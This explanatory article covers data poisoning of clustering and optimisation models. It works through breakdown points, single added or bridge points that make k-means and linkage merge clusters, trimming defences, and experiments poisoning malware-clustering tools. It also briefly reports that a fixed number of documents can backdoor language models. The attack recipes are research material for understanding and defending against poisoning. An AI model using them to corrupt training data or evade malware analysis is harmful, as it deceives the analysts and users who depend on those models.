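# Data poisoning: how a small amount of bad data can corrupt clustering and optimisation models

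## What is data poisoning, and how can a few records outweigh thousands?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the records a computer model learns from, to make the model wrong. The records may be e-mails, bank transactions, photographs, patient measurements or web pages. An attacker adds false records or alters genuine ones, and the model's owner trains on the whole collection without noticing the tampering. The damage appears later, when people use the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on e-mail spam filters followed in 2008.

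Much of the worry about data poisoning rests on the claim that a few bad records can spoil a model trained on a very large dataset. Thousands of accurate records sometimes outweigh one false record, as most people would expect, but whether they do depends on the arithmetic inside the model. A list of 1,000 numbers is enough to show why.

### Models that learn from records

A model here is a rule with adjustable numbers. For example, a model might predict a house's price by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Fitting the model means choosing those two numbers so that the predictions are close to the recorded prices. The loss is a single number that measures the model's error on its training data, often the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded values. The fitting procedure looks for the adjustable numbers that make the loss as small as possible.

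Every record adds a term to that sum, including a poisoned record, which is one that an attacker has added or altered so that the model learns something wrong. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who adds poisoned records to the clean set, so that the fitting procedure minimises the loss over both sets together. The procedure still works correctly, but it finds the best fit to corrupted data.

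Clustering sorts records into groups of similar members, such as customers with similar spending or malicious programs with similar behaviour, without right answers to compare against. The best-known method, k-means, divides the data into k groups so as to minimise the sum of squared distances from the records to their group's centre. In practice it starts from k provisional centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned records, and repeats until little changes. Because each centre is a mean, k-means is sensitive to outliers, which are records that lie far from the rest and can shift the mean towards them. *K-bMOM* (Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard, 2020) describes a more resistant variant built to address this problem. Linkage clustering instead repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so it has different weaknesses.

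People use "optimisation model" for two different things, and Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides for *Convex Optimization* describe both. In the first, the unknowns are a model's parameters, and the quantity to minimise is mainly prediction error on observed data. The house-price example is of this kind, as is most of machine learning. In the second, the unknowns are actions, such as which shares to trade, how to schedule a workforce or where to send resources. The quantity to minimise is a cost or a risk, subject to constraints such as a budget. Data enter this second kind of model as inputs, such as estimates of demand or future returns, so a poisoned record can make the wrong decision look like the best one.

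### Attacks, accidents and trick inputs

NIST uses "data poisoning" only for cases where an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies records. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also makes intent part of its definition, but includes tampering with models that have already been trained. Accidental errors, such as typing mistakes, sensor drift and mismatched units, don't count under either definition.

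A typing slip and a planted value of the same size do the same damage, but an attacker can choose where the bad values fall. Suppose ten records out of 1,000 are each wrong by 20 units. If each error is as likely to be up as down, they partly cancel, and the mean typically moves by about 0.06. An attacker who makes all ten errors in the same direction moves it by 0.2. The gap can be much wider in models that sort things into classes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that flipping the class labels of randomly chosen records can do far less damage than flipping those of the best-chosen records. Finding the best choice is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate it. Experience with accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do.

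In what NIST calls an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the input to a trained model without changing the model or its training data. For example, adding faint noise to an image can make the model classify it as a different object. Poisoning differs because it changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attacker can poison a spam filter's training data for different purposes. An availability attack makes the filter useless in general, so that users lose the service. NIST describes an early example in which researchers wrote training e-mails labelled "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block mail people wanted. A targeted attack might make the filter block one particular firm's invoices while everything else works. In a backdoor attack, which is subtler still, the filter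 learns from poisoned records to let through any message that contains a set signal, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs, and NIST knows of no other class of attack with that requirement.

The attacker's aim affects how soon anyone notices the attack. A successful availability attack lowers the accuracy figures that most model owners already monitor, while a targeted attack or a backdoor can leave those figures almost unchanged.

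Published attacks also differ greatly in how much they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker without full access can often gather similar data, train a stand-in model, design poisoned records against it and hope they work on the real one. Cinà and colleagues find that most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge rely on this method. However, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that attacks that use only the training data, with no knowledge of the model or how its owners train it, are weak and often fail on deep neural networks. Researchers study attackers with full knowledge because they represent the worst case, and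 such attackers probably need far fewer records than an outsider would.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. Some can only add records, and others can alter existing ones. Some can choose the labels, but criminals who submit files to a malware-sharing service, for example, cannot, because antivirus software labels the files. Researchers call an attack without control of the labels "clean-label", and NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors whose author can also choose the labels. The size of the permitted change matters too, because an attacker who can only alter a photograph imperceptibly has much less power than one who can replace it.

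### Share and count

People often confuse two measures of how much poison a dataset contains. The poison count is the number of poisoned records, and the poison share is the fraction of all records that are poisoned.

Most of the older literature measures poisoning as a share of the training set. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into those that poison up to 10% of the set, up to 30%, and more. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, give just under 30% as the usual limit on the share an attacker may control. In a laboratory dataset of 2,000 records, 10% means 200 records, which one determined person could produce. In a collection of a billion web pages, it means a hundred million pages, which is too many for a plausible attack.

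A count of bad records can mislead if the size of the dataset is left out, since 100 records are half of a dataset of 200 but only 0.01% of a dataset of a million. For many methods, the damage depends on that share. For others, the share seems hardly to matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor both in a language model where they made up 0.0035% of the training text and in a larger one where they made up 0.00016%. A claim that "a tiny amount" of bad data corrupted a model is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the count or the share was tiny, and which of them determines the damage as the dataset grows.

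### One record against 999

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, of which 999 have the value 50 and one poisoned record, 0.1% of the data, has the value 50,050. The total is 100,000, so the mean is 100, double what it would be if every record were 50. The median, the middle value when the records are sorted, is still 50.

The mean in this toy example is already a fitted model, because it is the single number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the records. Here the mean is 100. The 999 clean records each lie 50 below it, for a total of 49,950, which balances the one poisoned record lying 49,950 above. Moving the number back towards 50 would reduce the total squared distance to the clean records, but it would increase the squared distance to the poisoned record by more, because squaring gives large distances disproportionate weight.

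If the loss adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, the median minimises it. Moving the summary from 50 to 51 puts it one unit further from 999 records and one unit closer to a single record, so the total loss rises by 998 however far away the single record lies. A record can still pull the answer up or down, but being extreme gives it no extra weight.

One false record can shift the mean of even a very large dataset if nothing restricts the record's value. If 999,999 records each have the value 50, an attacker can raise the mean to 100 by adding a single record with the value 50,000,050. With a larger dataset, the attacker would need a larger false value to produce the same shift, but still only one record.

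Statisticians measure this fragility with the breakdown point. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and Donoho and Huber developed a version for finite datasets in the early 1980s. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines that version as the smallest share of records, k out of n, that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value when replaced with arbitrary values. For the mean, one record is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 records and 0.0001% for a million. For the median, it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number, divided by n, which for 1,000 records is 500/1,000, or half.

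Davies and Gather show that half is also the upper limit for any estimate of a dataset's centre that moves with the data (if every record rises by 10, so does the estimate). Intuitively, once there are as many false records as true ones, there is no way to tell from the data which set is which.

### When values have a limit

The value 50,050 had such a large effect because the system put no limit on the values it accepted. Suppose instead that the records are exam marks, and the system rejects anything below 0 or above 100. Let e be the fraction of records that are poisoned, c the mean of the clean records and p the mean of the poisoned ones. The mean of the whole dataset is then (1 − e)c + ep, which differs from the clean mean by e(p − c). Both c and p lie between 0 and 100, so they differ by at most 100, and the attacker can shift the mean by at most 100e.

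A poison share of 0.1% can now move the mean by at most 0.1. In the dataset of 50s, one bad record in 1,000 can raise the mean to at most 50.05. An attacker who wants to raise it from 50 to 60 must control a fifth of the data, which is 200 records out of 1,000 or 200,000 out of a million. The possible harm therefore depends on the share of records that are poisoned, so a larger dataset is safer against any fixed number of bad records.

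Many real quantities have no natural maximum, but in practice a check for outliers limits how extreme a poisoned record can be. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) says that poisoned records should avoid extreme values if they are to be at all hard to detect. An attacker who expects such a check has to place records closer to the normal data and use more of them. The check constrains the attacker less when each record holds thousands of measurements, since small offsets in all of them can add up to a large overall distance.

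Even when values are limited to a fixed range, one bad record can change an estimate drastically, and a method with a high breakdown point can do worse than one with a low one. Suppose 501 of 1,001 exam marks are 100 and the other 500 are 0. The median is 100. Changing one mark from 100 to 0 moves the median to 0, the full width of the scale, while the mean falls by about 0.1. The breakdown point doesn't measure this, because it concerns only whether bad records can move an estimate without limit. The median resists extreme values, but it can jump when the data split into two nearly equal groups that are far apart.

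The damaging record doesn't need to look odd, either. Davies and Gather give a list of eleven values between 1.0 and 1.9, five of which are 1.3, and measure their spread by the median distance from the median. That spread is 0.2. Changing the 1.0 to 1.3, a value already common in the list, reduces the measured spread to zero. The same measure withstands far more tampering in a dataset without repeated values, so a method's vulnerability depends partly on the clean data. Methods that make all-or-nothing choices are especially suspect. Clustering makes many such choices, because a record belongs to one group or another and two groups either merge or stay apart.

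The number of records an attacker must poison also depends on the attacker's aim. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that backdoor attacks usually alter less than 10% of the training data and that attacks on chosen cases also tend to need a small share, while the availability attacks it reviews assume that the attacker can alter every record. Part of that gap comes from a difference in what the attackers can do, because the paper puts attacks that add records or alter them without restriction in a separate category. But even when attackers have the same powers, damaging the results for one small group takes fewer records than damaging them for the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 patient records with values from 0 to 100, 50 of them from people with a rare condition, and a model estimates a mean for each condition. If an attacker alters 10 of those 50 records, only 0.1% of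 the dataset is poisoned, and the overall mean moves by at most 0.1. But 20% of the rare group is poisoned, and its estimate can be wrong by as much as 20 points because the other 9,950 records don't contribute to it. According to NIST, real attacks on such subgroups also need only a small number of poisoned records, and that number grows with the size of the subgroup.

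## When can a few added points change a clustering?

An attacker can change how a clustering method groups existing points just by adding new ones. On the same data, a single added point can change one method's grouping, while another method can withstand hundreds. An example small enough to check by hand shows why. An analyst wants to divide a dataset into two clusters, and it has 500 points at position 0 on a line and 500 at position 10.

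### One distant point against k-means

Suppose 500 points lie at 0 and 500 at 10. With two centres, k-means puts one on each group, and the loss is zero. An attacker then adds one point, d units beyond the second group. If the new point joins the group at 10, the loss is about d² (exactly 500/501 of d², because the centre shifts slightly towards the new point). If the new point gets its own centre, the other centre must cover both genuine groups from position 5. Each of the 1,000 genuine points is then 5 units from its centre, so the loss is 1,000 × 25 = 25,000. Once d exceeds about 158, this second arrangement has the lower loss, and a single added point, about 0.1% of the data, causes the two genuine groups to merge.

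The required distance grows only with the square root of the dataset's size. With n points in each group and a gap of g between the groups, merging them adds ng²/2 to the sum of squared distances, so the added point must lie about g√(n/2) beyond the second group. For a dataset of a million points, that is 5,000 units instead of 158, but one point is still enough if nothing limits where it can lie.

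Plain distances help less here than they do for a single average. K-medians, which adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, merges the two groups once the added point lies more than 5,000 units out. A median resists one extreme value when it has to summarise all the data, but a method with several centres can give one of them to the extreme value. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, a survey chapter, report that no dataset protects k-means, or the related k-medoids method, against a point that can lie arbitrarily far away. (K-medoids also uses plain distances, but its centres must be actual data points.)

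The attacker needs far more points if the system limits their positions. Suppose it rejects anything outside the range from 0 to 20, and the attacker puts m points at 20. Leaving them with the group at 10 adds 100 × 500m/(500 + m) to the sum of squared distances, which exceeds 25,000 only when m is more than 500. The attacker therefore has to add a third group larger than either genuine one. Spreading the points out reduces the number slightly, since 450 at 20 and 30 at 7.5 also merge the genuine groups, but those 480 points are still 32% of the enlarged dataset. With a million genuine points, the same attack would need 480,000 added points.

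### How one point misleads linkage clustering

Linkage clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when it reaches the number of clusters the analyst asked for, or when the closest two are further apart than a preset cut-off. Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the shortest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. Complete linkage uses the longest such distance, and average linkage uses the mean of all of them.

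In the example, identical points merge first, leaving one cluster at 0 and one at 10. Suppose the attacker has added one point at 21. The genuine groups are 10 apart and the added point is 11 from the nearer one, so all three kinds of linkage merge the genuine groups and stop, with the added point as the second cluster. K-means would merge the groups only if the attacker put at least 353 points at 21. With linkage, one point is enough whether each genuine group has 500 points or 500,000, because the calculation never uses the size of the groups.

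The attacker can also add points inside the range of the genuine data. If the analyst uses single linkage with a cut-off of 7, the groups at 0 and 10 stay apart. A point added at 5 is within 7 of both groups, so it joins them into one cluster. García-Escudero and colleagues call such points "bridge points" and note that standard outlier checks cannot detect them because none of their coordinates is unusual.

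If the data have only these two groups and the analyst asks for two clusters, a bridge point leaves the groups separate, because it joins one of them and the merging stops. It can change the result if there is a third group, say 500 points at 18. On the clean data, single linkage merges the groups at 10 and 18, which are 8 apart. With a point added at 5, it merges the groups at 0 and 10 instead and leaves the group at 18 separate.

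Complete linkage produces the same error if the added point is at 6. The point joins the group at 10, and the largest distance between this enlarged cluster and the group at 18 becomes 12. The largest distance to the group at 0 is only 10, so that group merges with the cluster first. Average linkage resists this attack because one point among 501 raises the mean distance between the groups at 10 and 18 only from 8 to 8.01. But averaging did not protect against the point at 21, because that point never joined a genuine group.

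### What holds for well-separated data in general

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, asked how far this contrast holds beyond particular examples. Their attacker can add points anywhere in a space where no two points are more than 1 unit apart. Without this limit, a single outlier can defeat every standard method they studied.

They define three properties:

- A clustering is α-separable if α times the largest distance within any cluster is smaller than the smallest distance between points in different clusters.
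- It is β-balanced if no cluster contains more than a fraction β of the points. For k equal clusters, β is 1/k.
- The original data are δ-robust to the added points if the clusterings with and without those points disagree on at most a fraction δ of all pairs of original points. They disagree on a pair if one puts the two points together and the other puts them apart.

For single, complete and average linkage, Ackerman and colleagues prove that k − 1 added points can be enough to push all the original data into one cluster, however large the dataset and however well separated its clusters. The attacker places the added points further from the data, and from each other, than the width of the data. The enlarged dataset then divides very clearly into k clusters, with each added point alone and all the original data together. Linkage always finds a division like this, where every distance within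 a cluster is shorter than every distance between clusters. All three methods measure the distance between two clusters as a value between the shortest and longest distances between their points, so merges within clusters come first. With ten equal clusters, nine added points change whether two original points share a cluster for 90% of pairs.

This attack works only if the genuine data occupy less than half the width that the input checks allow. If the data fill that range, the attacker has to rely on bridge points. Sensitivity to a few points is sometimes appropriate. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of siting fire stations so that no household is too far from one, where a few remote houses should affect the answer.

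For k-means they prove a limit on the damage. If there are n original points, m added points and a largest distance of s within any original cluster, then

δ ≤ (8/α²)(1 + 4m/(ns²)) + 2kβ².

For k-medians and k-medoids, the first term becomes (4/α)(1 + 2m/(ns)), which shrinks more slowly as separation increases. In both versions, the number of added points matters only as a proportion of the original data.

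The last term is a problem because it does not shrink when the attacker adds fewer points. Suppose there are ten equal clusters, each at most 0.04 wide and more than 0.8 apart, so that α is 20, and the attacker increases the number of points by 0.1%. The first term is 0.07 and the last is 0.2, so the theorem allows up to 27% of pairs to change. The most thorough reshuffle into ten equal clusters, in which each new cluster takes a tenth of every old one, changes only 18%. In general, such a reshuffle of k equal clusters changes a fraction 2/k − 2/k² of pairs, which is always below the last term's 2/k, so the theorem as stated never rules out a reshuffle into equal clusters. It can rule out the collapse of everything into one cluster, but only if there are at least four clusters.

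The proof compares the clusterings without and with the added points to the well-separated clusters, and doubles the allowance to cover both comparisons. If k-means recovers the well-separated clusters from the clean data, only the second comparison is needed, and the proof gives half the theorem's bound, or 13.5% in this example.

| What happens to the ten clusters | Pairs that change | Does the 27% bound exclude it? | Does the 13.5% bound exclude it? |
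|---|---|---|---|
| Two merge | 2% | No | No |
| Four merge | 12% | No | No |
| The most thorough reshuffle | 18% | No | Yes |
| Five merge | 20% | No | Yes |
| All ten merge | 90% | Yes | Yes |

Even the halved bound never rules out merging two clusters, which may be all the attacker wants, but a direct calculation does rule it out here. Any clustering that merges two of these clusters has a loss of at least 0.032 per original point, because so many distant points then share a centre. Keeping the ten clusters and letting the added points join them gives a loss of at most 0.0056 per original point, so merging cannot be optimal. On these figures, it could become optimal only if the attacker added points numbering more than about 0.75% of the original dataset. The bound is weak because the proof allows very generously for clusters that split, and k-means is probably safer on well-separated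 data than the theorem guarantees.

### Why the starting centres matter

These bounds apply to the clustering with the lowest possible loss, which is often too hard to find. Most k-means software instead uses Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from provisional centres and improves them round by round until nothing changes. The result may be far from the best.

Lloyd's algorithm can start from centres that are far apart. The first centre is the point furthest from the origin, and each later one is the point furthest from those already chosen. With clean, well-separated data, this puts one centre in each cluster. With the added point at 21, the starting centres are 21 and 0. The group at 10 is 10 units from the centre at 0 and 11 from the centre at 21, so it joins the group at 0. Their shared centre moves to 5, and the algorithm stops. The loss is 25,000. Keeping the genuine groups apart would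 reduce it to about 121, but Lloyd's algorithm never compares the two results. Ackerman and colleagues prove that k − 1 points can defeat Lloyd's algorithm with these starting centres, just as they defeat linkage.

Starting from randomly chosen data points avoids the problem, because a few added points are unlikely to be among them. Practitioners usually repeat the process and keep the result with the lowest loss. Ackerman and colleagues prove that a run that starts with one centre in each genuine cluster keeps those clusters intact, provided they are well separated and the smallest is large enough relative to the number of added points. In the ten-cluster example, the smallest cluster needs about 2.6 times as many points as the attacker adds.

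Such a start is rare when there are many clusters. With ten equal clusters, ten random points fall in ten different clusters about once in 2,800 attempts. To meet the theorem's condition with 95% confidence, an analyst would need roughly 80,000 runs, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who does ten or twenty.

### Why the data matter as much as the method

When the genuine clusters are less obvious than they have been so far, one ordinary-looking point can change the result even for k-means. Suppose 250 points lie at each corner of a rectangle 10 units wide and 10.001 tall, and the analyst wants two clusters. K-means separates the top from the bottom, with a loss of 25,000, because separating left from right would give a loss of 25,005. An attacker then adds one point halfway up the right-hand side. The point adds nothing to the loss of the left–right split, because it lies exactly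 on the right-hand cluster's centre, but it adds about 50 to the loss of the top–bottom split. K-means therefore switches to the left–right split, and half of all pairs of points go from being grouped together to being separated, or the reverse.

No choice of method fully solves this problem, because one grouping fits the data barely better than the other. García-Escudero and Gordaliza pointed out in 1999 that a clustering method's breakdown point depends heavily on the dataset, so later researchers calculated it only for datasets with clearly separated clusters. García-Escudero and colleagues explain that even for these datasets, no method can have a breakdown point above the smallest cluster's share of the data, because a compact group of added points of that size will attract a centre more strongly than the genuine cluster does.

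Robustness can also differ between clusters in the same dataset. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore adapted the breakdown point to single clusters. After points are added, the original cluster is compared with the new cluster most similar to it. If the two are not similar enough, the original cluster has dissolved. The dissolution point measures how much contamination that takes. A small cluster can dissolve while large ones survive, and an average over all pairs of points would hardly change.

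The number of clusters matters too. If the analyst asks for three clusters instead of two, the point at 21 gets its own cluster and the groups at 0 and 10 stay apart. *Some issues in robust clustering* (Hennig, 2023) reports that when a standard statistical criterion is used to choose the number of clusters, reasonably well-separated ones can survive even a large percentage of added outliers. That result concerns mixture models, which describe each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution. Extra clusters help less when the outliers are scattered, because each outlier may need its own.

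Clustering methods also look much safer when no attacker chooses the changes. *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) shows that linkage methods tolerate small errors in the positions of existing points if the clusters are well separated. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) reports that, on many real datasets, deleting one point has little effect on single linkage on average, although the worst case is poor. An attacker aims for the worst case, so neither result offers much reassurance about a bridge deliberately placed between clusters.

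*Stability of Partitions Induced by Nearest-Center Assignment Under Perturbations* (Sabit and Anjum, 2026) gives a condition under which moving points does not change their clusters. Each point belongs to the nearest of several fixed centres, and its margin is its distance to the next-nearest centre minus its distance to its own. If every point moves less than half the smallest margin, none changes cluster. For example, with centres at 0 and 10, a point at 10 has a margin of 10 and is safe if it moves less than 5. A point at 5.1 has a margin of only 0.2, so a move of just over 0.1 towards 0 is enough to switch it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a point at 15 also has a margin of 10 but would have to move 10 units to reach the boundary.

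This guarantee covers an attacker who slightly alters records after the analyst has fixed the centres, but added points can move the centres when k-means runs again. The clustering can also change suddenly while the margins are still large. In the two-group example, an added point 159 units beyond the second group would move that group's centre by only about 0.3 units if it joined the group, and every genuine point would still be far closer to its own centre than to the other. Yet at that distance, the arrangement with the lowest loss already merges the two groups.

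### Discarding suspicious points

Trimmed k-means protects the centres by leaving out a preset share of the points. It runs Lloyd's algorithm from several sets of random starting centres and keeps the result with the lowest loss. In each round, it sets aside the points furthest from their nearest centre and updates the centres using only the rest. A point set aside in one round can return in the next. With 1% trimming, a single added point at 21, or at 21,000, no longer merges the groups at 0 and 10. García-Escudero and colleagues report that on large datasets with clearly separated clusters, the breakdown point about equals the trimming share, and that trimming can remove bridge points as well as distant ones.

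The drawback of trimming is that a small genuine cluster can look the same as a group of outliers. Suppose the two large groups follow bell curves centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and eight more points, perhaps patients with a rare disease, form a similar group around 30. If the analyst asks for three clusters, ordinary k-means finds all three. With 1% trimming, the method must discard ten of the 1,008 points. It reaches a loss of about 660 by discarding all eight rare patients and using the spare centre to split one of the large groups. Keeping the rare group would leave a loss of about 920, so the method discards it, even though it might be the cluster a doctor most wants to find.

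García-Escudero and colleagues therefore advise against trimming a larger share of the data than the smallest cluster of interest contains. That requires the analyst to know roughly how small a real cluster might be, and Hennig argues that no method can decide this from the data alone. In *Robust Trimmed k-means*, Dorabiala, Kutz and Aravkin (2021) offer a variant that detects outliers and assigns clusters at the same time, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to estimate the share of outliers, which the method needs as an input. They also dismiss the original trimmed k-means as unable to repair a bad initial clustering. This criticism seems fair for a single run, but less so for a procedure that trims from the first step and compares the results from many starting points.

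Discarding the correct share of points doesn't guarantee a good clustering. In *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering*, Coretto and Hennig (2017) generated 500 points with 20 measurements each, 187 of which were background noise around five clusters. They tested TCLUST, a relative of trimmed k-means that allows clusters of different shapes, and set it to discard 33% of the points, the average share of noise in data generated this way. It misclassified 49% of the points and found none of the five clusters. Their own method, which treats points in sparse regions as noise without fixing their number in advance, misclassified 8.8%. In a second dataset, with two outliers among 100 points, TCLUST with the correct 2% setting misclassified 11%, while an unprotected ordinary mixture model misclassified only the two outliers. Both examples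 were built to be difficult and used random noise instead of an attacker. In a wider comparison that Coretto and Hennig cite, each method was best in at least one setting.

Linkage needs a different remedy, because a bridge joins clusters through a few close links. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) constructs data in which each point is misleadingly close to one point in the wrong group, and all three standard linkage methods merge these false pairs first. The paper proposes a more robust form of linkage. García-Escudero and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind by Balcan and Gupta, which first joins points that have enough neighbours in common and then compares the resulting groups by median distances. One bridge point has little effect on either step.

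Another approach is to cluster many random samples that are small enough for most to contain no outliers. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues do this with k-means. In each round, they draw random blocks of points, update the centres separately in each block, and keep the centres from the block with the median loss. If 1% of the data are outliers, most blocks will be clean only if they have at most 68 points. If 10% are outliers, the limit is six points, which is too few to find even six clusters because each block must have more points than there are clusters. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues warn that small blocks can also miss small genuine clusters. Like outliers with the same share, a cluster with 1% of the data is absent from about half of all 68-point blocks.

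## How badly have attacks damaged clustering systems in experiments?

In 2008, Dutrisac and Skillicorn described two ways to mislead a clustering method. An attacker can hide points by placing them near the edge of an existing cluster, or can add points between two clusters so that the method merges them. Both matter in computer security because analysts use clustering to sort malware (malicious programs) collected from the internet, and the criminals who write it can submit their own samples. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) tested both ideas on single linkage, a clustering method that security tools often use.

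### Measuring the damage

Their main experiments simulate an availability attack. The attacker adds a limited number of points and tries to make the grouping of the genuine points as different as possible from what it was before. To measure that difference, Biggio and colleagues write each clustering as a table Y, with a row for each genuine point, a column for each cluster, and a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster. Multiplying Y by its own transpose gives a larger table, YYᵀ, which has a 1 for every pair of points that share a cluster. If Y′ is the clustering after the attack, the distance between the two is

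d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where the bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each pair that changes from together to apart, or the reverse, appears twice in the table, so d is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs. When two groups of 500 points merge, for example, 250,000 pairs change and d is about 707.

The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. Finding the best set of points to add would take too long, because measuring a point's effect exactly means running the clustering again. Biggio and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which adds one point at a time, choosing the most damaging of a few candidates in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. Some versions estimate the damage instead of recalculating it. One of these also favours points that bring two large clusters closer without yet joining them, which helps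 when a gap is too wide for a single point to bridge.

The simulated defender also has an advantage, because after each point is added, the software uses whichever number of clusters best reproduces the clean result. Real software wouldn't have the clean result to compare against, so the same points might do more damage in practice.

### Crafted points and random points

Biggio and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of three datasets. These were artificial points in two dimensions, malware described by six measurements of its web traffic, and 784-pixel images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. For comparison, they also added points at random positions within the range of the data. The table gives the average number of pieces each original cluster broke into.

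| Dataset | Genuine points | Added points | Poison share | Pieces, random points | Pieces, crafted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.15 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 | 5% | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Digits | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1.00 | 33.9 |

Bridges join clusters, but they can also lead the software to break clusters up. A point in the middle of a gap halves the distance that keeps two clusters apart. To separate them again, the software has to lower its cut-off below half the gap, which splits genuine clusters whose members lie further apart than that. This probably also explains why the damage was worst for the digits, where two crafted images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to cause the collapse. In data with hundreds of measurements, even the closest images of the same digit can be almost as far apart as images of different digits, so a lower cut-off breaks many genuine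 links at once.

The figure of 34 pieces depends on the experiment's limit of 100 clusters, which the software reached. Divided among three digits, 100 clusters is about 33 each. The count also ignores the size of the pieces, so a cluster of 330 images counts as 34 pieces even if 297 images stay together and the other 33 split off singly. Almost every piece still contained only one digit, and an analyst who expected a handful of clusters would notice that the software had produced 100.

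The random images did not change how the digits were clustered because random pixels resemble no digit. The software could create more clusters, so each random image received its own. If the number of clusters had been fixed at three, the ten random images would probably have taken the spare clusters and forced the digits together, as distant points generally do in linkage methods. The comparison also does not show that accidental errors are harmless, since a mislabelled or blurred image looks far more like the genuine data than random pixels do.

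### Malware that misleads a malware tool

A data point that works in theory is useful to an attacker only if a real record can produce it. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* using Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Malheur runs each program in an isolated environment, records which system functions it calls, and converts these calls into a list of yes-or-no entries. The simulated attacker starts with real malware and only adds behaviour, so that each poisoned program can still do what its author intended.

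The first test used half of a public collection of 3,131 malware samples and reserved the other half for choosing the cut-off. On the clean data, Malheur found 40 clusters. With 2% poison (about 30 programs), the strongest attacks reduced these to five, and with 5% (about 80 programs), everything ended up in one cluster. Biggio and colleagues conclude that 3% can be enough to subvert the process completely. Programs with randomly added behaviour had no effect here either. The clusters merged in this experiment instead of breaking up, probably because the cut-off came from clean data and didn't adapt to the attack.

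The same attack worked less well on 329 more recent samples from five malware families. It merged some clusters and then stalled, because the remaining bridges would have been too far from the clusters to join them. Suppose, for example, that one program calls only function A and another calls only function B. On Malheur's scale they are 1.41 apart, and a program that calls both is 0.77 from each. The cut-off for these samples was 0.63, so the combined program joins neither, and no program lies closer to the middle because a function call is either present or absent. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attacker had too few behaviours to work with in the newer samples. But the newer data had nearly as many behaviours as the older data (78 against 85), so wider gaps between the families may be a better explanation.

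The damage was still considerable. The distance d reached 250, which Biggio and colleagues describe as 250 changed pairs, but their formula gives about 31,000 changed pairs, or 58% of all pairs in the dataset.

This is the closest of these experiments to a real security system, but it made the attack easier in two ways. The attacker knew everything, including the cut-off. Biggio and colleagues also switched off a Malheur feature that saves time by clustering a small set of representative programs, called prototypes, instead of all of them. They explain that prototypes would have added a step similar to complete linkage, which would have required a substantially different attack. *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering* (2014) presents an attack designed for that method and reports that it works on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

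### Altering a record instead of adding one

Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper also includes a targeted attack, in which the attacker alters existing records to hide them in another cluster. The researchers took 100 images of the digit 3, about 9% of the dataset, and shifted each one towards the most similar 6. A moderate change put all the 3s in the same cluster as the 6s, although the images still looked like 3s. Larger changes worked less well. After a moderate change, some of the altered images lay between the two clusters and connected the rest, but moving them further broke that connection.

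Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, asked how much an attacker could do by altering one record. The attacker needs to know the data and roughly how the method measures distance, but not how the algorithm works. The attacker can also run the clustering to see the result. The attack takes the record in one cluster that is closest to the centre of the other, then looks for a small change to it that makes other records switch clusters.

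In the most damaging case, changing one image out of 363 put 24 images in the wrong cluster. That attack was on Ward's method, a form of linkage that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances. Attacks on k-means did less damage. Altering one record moved that record and four others to a different cluster in a dataset of 400 hand postures, and that record and one other in a dataset of 140 wheat kernels. One reason for the difference may be that Ward's method never undoes a merge, so a different choice early on can move a whole block of records to another cluster.

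Chhabra and colleagues chose changes that would not make the altered record stand out. By their measure, at least a tenth of the genuine records were about as unusual or more so. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) repeated the attack in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* and found that some pixels in the altered images were brighter than the image format allows, so a simpler check would have caught some of the changes. When they capped those pixels at the permitted maximum, the number of misplaced images fell from 24 to 21.

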